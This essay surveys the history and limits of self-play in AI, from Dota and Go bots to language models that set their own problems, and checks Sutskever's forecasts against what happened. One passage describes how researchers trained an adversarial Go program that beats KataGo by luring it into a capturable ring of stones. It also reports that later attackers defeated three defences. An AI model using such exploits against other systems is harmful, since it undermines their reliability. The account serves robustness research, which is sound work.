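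Go programs show a similar gain. ELF OpenGo, an open-source version of AlphaGo Zero, took two weeks on 2,000 graphics processors to become superhuman, according to *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020). KataGo, a later open-source program, improved the training method. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) gives a crude estimate that KataGo used self-play computation about ten times as efficiently as Leela Zero, which volunteers trained with donated computing time.

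The rating scale also makes OpenAI Five's early progress look more dramatic than it was. On OpenAI's scale, a random player is rated 0, and an agent rated 8.3 points above another beats it about 80% of the time. OpenAI Five quickly climbed to about 200, or 24 such steps. Berner and colleagues suspect this is partly because bad players are easy to beat consistently, so an agent can climb many steps before it has learned anything difficult.

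### What self-play never visits

Self-play produces data only about situations that the agents reach. Sutskever's assurance of 20 July 2017 that the one-against-one bot was "no longer exploitable", preserved in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, soon proved wrong. Three weeks later, OpenAI invited players at a Dota tournament to beat it by any means they liked. In more than 1,000 games, they found three kinds of exploit:

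- Players lured the enemy creeps into chasing them around the map, until dozens were following them and the bot's tower eventually fell.
- They bought two items that made them faster than the bot at the start, which gave them an early kill and a lead to build on.
- Highly skilled players landed several damaging spells in quick succession before the bot had grown stronger.

OpenAI thought it could fix these weaknesses much as it had fixed the magic wand problem, but that requires a person to find each weakness first and add it to training.

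OpenAI Five was much harder to exploit. In a four-day public trial, it won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. Players abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, often because they were losing but sometimes before the main game had begun. Without those games, its win rate was still 99.0%. Its 42 losses were to 29 of the 3,193 teams, so some teams beat it more than once and may have found weaknesses they could reuse.

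KataGo is far stronger than any human at Go, but in 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported that they had trained an opponent specifically to beat a fixed copy of it. The opponent won more than 97% of games even when KataGo searched deeply enough to be superhuman. It led KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group and then captured the ring, which KataGo did not recognise as in danger until too late. The opponent won this way without playing good Go overall. A strong human player learned the method and used it without a computer's help.

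KataGo's developers responded by adding such positions to its training. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: this one, repeated training against new attackers, and a different type of network. Some of them stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three. Millions of games against itself had made KataGo excellent in the positions that good players reach, but not reliable in the strange positions that an attacker can create.

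### Can computation create information?

There is also an objection in principle to Sutskever's remark that self-play gives "something out of nothing". The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, states that processing data cannot add information about their source. If X is data from a source W, and Y is the result of any calculation on X, then

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A related result holds for the length of the shortest program that produces something. The rules of chess and AlphaZero's training algorithm fit into a short program, so on this measure the trained network contains hardly any more information than that program.

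Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, reply that these results assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer could work out perfect chess from the rules by checking every possible continuation, so it would learn nothing from AlphaZero. No real computer can do this, so a learner with limited compute can know the rules and still lack the skills that follow from them.

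They define a measure of what such a learner can extract from data X. Among all programs P that run within a time limit T and assign probabilities to the data, choose P*, the one that minimises

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

The first part is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits still needed to specify the data given the program. The length of P* is the data's epiplexity, or learnable structure, and the second part is the remaining randomness. Coin tosses have almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts them. A simple repeating pattern also has little, because a very short program predicts it perfectly. Data has high epiplexity when predicting it takes a long program full of reusable regularities.

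In practice, Finzi and colleagues estimate it by training neural networks. A rough estimate is the area between a network's falling error curve and its final error, which is large when the network keeps learning for a long time. A stricter method trains a second network on the first one's output and adds up the differences between their predictions throughout training.

One experiment demonstrated the idea with rows of cells that are each 0 or 1 and change according to a fixed rule. Neural networks had to predict a row after 48 steps. They quickly mastered one rule, made no progress on another whose output looked random, and kept improving on a third. All three rules were equally short and took the same amount of computation to run, but only the third produced much learnable structure. Computation can therefore create information for a learner with limited compute, but it can also produce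 only noise.

This answers the objection in principle, although Finzi and colleagues did not measure the epiplexity of AlphaZero's games. They note that its networks have tens of millions of parameters while the rules of chess take up a few hundred bytes, and argue that computation produced the difference. The parameter count is only indirect evidence, since a network can be much larger than the knowledge it holds. AlphaZero's victories are better evidence that its games contained something to learn.

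Their chess experiment used games between people on Lichess. Some networks learned to predict a game's moves and then its final position, while others learned the reverse order. The reverse order is harder because the network has to work out how the position could have come about, and this order gave higher epiplexity. After further training on new tasks, both groups solved chess puzzles about equally well, but the networks trained in the harder order were clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

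Finzi and colleagues warn that what a network learns from data with high epiplexity may be irrelevant to the next task. They also found more learnable structure in chess games than in equally large samples of images, and the most in web text.

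## What the argument predicted about AI progress, and what happened

Sutskever thought that if self-play could produce general intelligence at all, it might do so quickly. At MIT he presented this as a "speculative digression" based on two premises, that a society of competing agents is a plausible place for fully general intelligence to emerge, and that the Dota bot's rapid improvement would carry over to such a society "once all the details are right". If both premises were true, he said, the agents should become more competent very rapidly as they live together.

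The second premise nearly assumes the conclusion, so the argument's importance depends on the first. The first premise is false if success among the agents depends on skills that are useful only in their simulated society, or if nobody can build a simulator complex enough to require other skills. Agents might then improve rapidly but learn only how to succeed in that society, much as OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents learned little that helped them with other tasks.

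The second premise is also doubtful. The Dota bot had a fast simulator, a clear winner in every game, and engineers who kept improving the system. A society with trade and politics has no final score, so its agents could keep getting better at outmanoeuvring one another without improving by any standard that matters outside that society.

### The analogy with the human brain

Sutskever supported the first premise with an argument from evolution. He believed that competition for standing in the tribe had enlarged the human brain. Biologists call a similar idea the social brain hypothesis. Its best-known evidence is Robin Dunbar's finding in the 1990s that primates in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex, the outer layer of the brain.

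Later studies give social competition a smaller role. Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species in 2017 and found diet predicted brain size better than social life did. In 2018 Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner published a mathematical model of brain growth. It produced human-sized brains when about 60% of the challenges came from the environment, 30% from cooperation and 10% from competition between groups. Competition between individuals, the closest match to self-play, had little effect in the model.

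Biologists still disagree about Sutskever's claim about the brain. But even if he was right, our ancestors faced many other problems in the physical world besides competing with each other, while simulated agents face only the problems in their simulation.

### The forecast of July 2017

Sutskever had already given a timeline for this route about seven months before the lecture. In an email to Musk and Brockman on 12 July 2017, which OpenAI later published, he listed four milestones for the next three years and then described how AGI might follow.

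| Forecast | Implied date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Robotics "completely solved" | By July 2020 | Still unsolved in late 2026 |
| AI solves a long-standing unproven theorem | By July 2020 | AI had settled several famous open problems by 2026 |
| AI consistently wins programming competitions | By July 2020 | AI reached winning level at the top university contest in 2025 |
| Convincing chatbots, though none that passes the Turing test | By July 2020 | Passable chatbots in 2020, ChatGPT in November 2022 |
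| Enough compute for a chance of AGI from one overnight experiment, given the right algorithm | July 2021 at the earliest | Depends on the definition of AGI |
| Researchers find that algorithm in a competitive multi-agent simulation | Within 2 to 4 further years | Progress came by a different route |

The clearest failed prediction was about robotics. In June 2017 Sutskever expected OpenAI's robot hand to master at least one of three tricks within six months, such as solving a Rubik's cube. The hand solved a cube in October 2019, but it solved the hardest scrambles only 20% of the time. OpenAI confirmed in 2021 that it had disbanded its robotics team, and Wojciech Zaremba, who had led it, blamed a lack of data. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that the researcher Ege Erdil expects robots to do simple tasks such as folding laundry at roughly human speed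 in 2027.

The predictions about the theorem and the programming contests came true five or six years late. In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems set at the world finals of the ICPC, the leading university programming contest, while the best human team solved 11. Sutskever's forecast about chatbots was the most accurate. Google and Facebook both had bots in 2020 that could hold a reasonable conversation, and he was right that none would pass the Turing test by then. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that judges who chatted with a person and with GPT-4.5 took the model for the human 73% of the time.

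In Sutskever's AGI forecast, "as little as four years" is the earliest estimate for when the compute would arrive, not AGI itself. If the compute had arrived in July 2021, the algorithm would have followed between mid-2023 and mid-2025, so the absence of AGI in 2021 does not count against him. But he was firmer about the algorithm, and wrote that finding it "will actually happen" within two to four years of the compute arriving.

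International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the start of the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. By that standard, Sutskever was off by about a year, which is very close for a forecast made nine years earlier. Others use more demanding milestones. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040, while Daniel Kokotajlo, who debated him, expects superintelligence in 2027.

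Sutskever now also uses a more demanding standard: a system that learns as well as a human and so becomes superhuman. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him when such a system would arrive. He answered 5 to 20 years, or between 2030 and 2045.

His hardware forecast was also wrong. He expected deep-learning hardware to get ten times faster each year for four to five years, or 10,000 to 100,000 times faster in total. By Nvidia's figures, its leading chip for training neural networks performed about 125 trillion operations per second in 2017 and nearly 1,000 trillion in 2022, an eightfold gain. Companies made up much of the difference by connecting more chips. In Rescale's *Fireside Chat with Sam Altman*, recorded in early 2020, OpenAI's chief executive said the scale of the biggest models had grown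 about eightfold a year for about eight years.

In June 2017 Sutskever expected to solve one-against-one Dota within a month, and it took two. In the July email he also promised to "completely solve" adversarial examples, inputs designed to fool a neural network, by the end of August, but researchers were still finding such weaknesses in superhuman Go programs years later. His optimism was much more justified for Dota, which has a simulator and a score, than for adversarial examples, which have neither.

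### Self-play as a rule of thumb

OpenAI's leaders used the argument to decide what to build and to persuade others to fund it. On 31 January 2018, the day before Sutskever's scheduled MIT lecture, Musk told them that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure" compared with Google. Brockman replied that they had a "credible path" in software through self-play in a competitive multi-agent environment, an approach he said Dota and AlphaGo had "validated". He added that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years.

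"Validated" was too strong, because the Dota and Go results showed that self-play could master a game but didn't test whether a society of agents would develop general intelligence. The Dota results still affected expectations inside OpenAI. According to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Shivon Zilis, an adviser who kept Musk informed, wrote to him in April 2018 after talking to Altman that the bot's rapid improvement was making people at OpenAI worry that AGI was closer than they had thought.

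Altman later turned Sutskever's slogan into a physics analogy, telling the Rescale audience that compute and data are sometimes equivalent, like energy and mass in E = mc², because "you can use a lot of compute to generate a lot of data". His example was OpenAI Five, which he said had beaten the best team in the world with no data at all. His qualification, "in some cases", matters because OpenAI's compute had produced only experience of Dota.

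Alex Irpan, a robotics researcher at Google, had explained how special these cases were in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, an essay published two weeks after the MIT lecture. One of the best Atari agents of the time needed about 83 hours of play to match a typical human, while people pick up most of these games within minutes. Irpan also noted that the same program could succeed or fail depending only on its random starting numbers. He listed self-play among the features that make a problem easier, along with almost unlimited experience and a reward that the agent cannot cheat. He disagreed with the optimists about how many useful problems have these features.

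Compute can therefore replace data when a simulator is easy to run, a program can score the result, and the game exercises the skills that people want. Go meets all three conditions if the goal is a program that plays Go. Training a robot hand does not, because simulators reproduce friction and contact poorly, as Sutskever told the MIT audience. Essays are easy to generate, but no program can reliably score them. Negotiation has clear scores and a natural opponent, but Facebook researchers found in 2017 that bots trained against each other could get better at the game while drifting so far from ordinary English that people could no longer negotiate with them.

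### The route that progress took

OpenAI's priorities soon shifted. In December 2018, Altman told Musk that after a final Dota tournament "we'll call model-free RL complete", referring to the trial-and-error learning behind the bots. He also reported fast progress on language.

Language models first go through pretraining, in which they learn to predict text that people have written. Sutskever told Patel that pretraining's main strengths are that there is a huge amount of text and nobody has to think hard about which text to choose. He called this text the world "as projected by people onto text". A model trained on it starts with broad knowledge, which the Dota bots never had. Companies also liked pretraining because more compute and data reliably gave better results. But Sutskever stressed that the supply of text is finite, so the shortage of data that had drawn him to self-play eventually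 returned.

The next stage is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. The model writes a long attempt, the program grades it, and training applies the same R − b rule that Sutskever explained at MIT. Suppose a model tries a problem 16 times and gets it right 4 times. A common method uses the average score, 0.25, as b. Each correct attempt gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all 16 attempts succeed, or all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

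Sutskever's claim about data therefore holds even without an opponent, because the model's own attempts become its training data. He thought, based on what people said on Twitter, that companies were by then using more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. His claim about difficulty holds only in part. Problems still need to be neither too easy nor too hard, but there is no equal opponent to adjust them automatically. Pretraining also gets learning started, as the exploration reward did for OpenAI's wrestlers, because a network with random weights would fail every problem.

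Models still struggle to transfer what they learn to other tasks, and Sutskever said they generalise "dramatically worse than people". He had heard that all the AI companies have teams that create new tasks for reinforcement learning, and he suspected that these teams take ideas from the tests they want models to do well on. He compared the resulting models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and said that a student who does well after only 100 hours will probably have the better career.

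### Language models that set their own problems

If good tasks are scarce, a model could write its own. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues had one language model both invent and solve small programming puzzles. Each puzzle leaves out a program, its input or its output, and the solver has to supply the missing part. Running the code checks the answer. If the solver succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts, the reward for setting the puzzle is 1 − p, or zero if the solver always fails. The model therefore gets the most reward for setting puzzles that are hard but possible.

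The average score on coding and mathematics tests rose by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for one with 7 billion and 13.2 for one with 14 billion. The models improved at mathematics although they had practised only on code. This is better evidence of transfer than hide-and-seek provided, but the models had already learned a lot of mathematics in pretraining.

*SPIRAL* (2025) is closer to what Sutskever originally proposed, because its models play zero-sum games against themselves. After training only on Kuhn poker, a simplified poker with a three-card deck, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters improved by 8.6% on mathematics tests and 8.4% on tests of general reasoning. Training on 25,000 expert games helped less. Since poker cannot teach algebra, play most likely strengthened reasoning habits the model already had. Experiments like this also need strict controls,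 because Rulin Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that even random rewards could raise the mathematics scores of some Qwen models.

*R-Zero* (2025) brings back Sutskever's 50% rule. Two copies of a model become a challenger and a solver, and the challenger gets the highest reward when the solver succeeds half the time. No program checks the answers, so the system treats the solver's most common answer as correct. A 4-billion-parameter model gained about 6.5 points in mathematics. But as the problems became harder, the share of these answers that were actually correct fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds, so the model trained on more of its own mistakes.

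These systems tend to stop improving after a few rounds. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) report in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that R-Zero and its 2026 successor Dr. Zero, which trains search agents, peak early and then decline. Absolute Zero's problem-setter tends to produce programs that return their input unchanged.

Liu and colleagues repeated the Absolute Zero set-up on a small scale and estimated the epiplexity, or learnable structure, of the problems it generated. The estimate fluctuated dramatically instead of rising steadily. The solver got worse, and the problems came to follow only a few patterns. In a separate comparison, stronger problem-setters wrote problems with more learnable structure, and puzzles with a missing program had much more of it than the other two kinds. As solvers got larger, they extracted more structure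 up to a point and then less, perhaps because they began to memorise.

They argue that three things must happen for such a loop to keep improving:

- The parts of the system that set and check problems must improve along with the solver.
- The model must gain capacity, through more parameters or more time to reason.
- The system must seek out new information from outside, chosen to suit what it can currently learn.

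These conditions are plausible, but Liu and colleagues did not build a system that meets all three and show that it keeps improving. They also caution that researchers have not yet widely validated epiplexity. AlphaZero far surpassed human play with a fixed-size network and no outside information, but its opponent improved automatically and the rules of the game determined every result exactly. Language models that write and mark their own problems have neither advantage, so the first condition is probably the most urgent.

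### "Too narrow"

In the November 2025 interview, Sutskever told Patel that self-play had interested him because it offered a way to create models with compute alone, which matters if data is the ultimate bottleneck. But he now considered it "too narrow", at least in its older form, in which agents compete against each other. He said it was good only for skills such as negotiation, conflict, strategy and certain social skills.

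This amounts to giving up the first premise of his MIT argument. In 2018 he hoped general intelligence would emerge from a society that included negotiation and social skills. By 2025 he treated these skills as a limited set of abilities, useful to anyone who wants them.

He added that self-play was now being used in a different form. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. In prover-verifier training, one model produces solutions and another looks for mistakes. A model that acts as a judge can likewise be rewarded for finding errors. These methods keep an opponent that improves as the agent does, but apply it to questions people care about instead of a game.

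He also thought competition could make AI systems more varied. He said models from different companies resemble one another because they train on much the same text. If several agents work on a problem and can see one another's approaches, each has a reason to try something different. This is a smaller role than he gave competition in 2017.

On 26 August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported that Sutskever "remains silent" about the work of his company, Safe Superintelligence. Gavin Baker, one of the company's investors, expected it to launch its first language model within days. Experts speculated that the model would update its weights while reading. This would fit Sutskever's wish in 2018 for systems that never stop training, but unlike self-play, it would not need an opponent.
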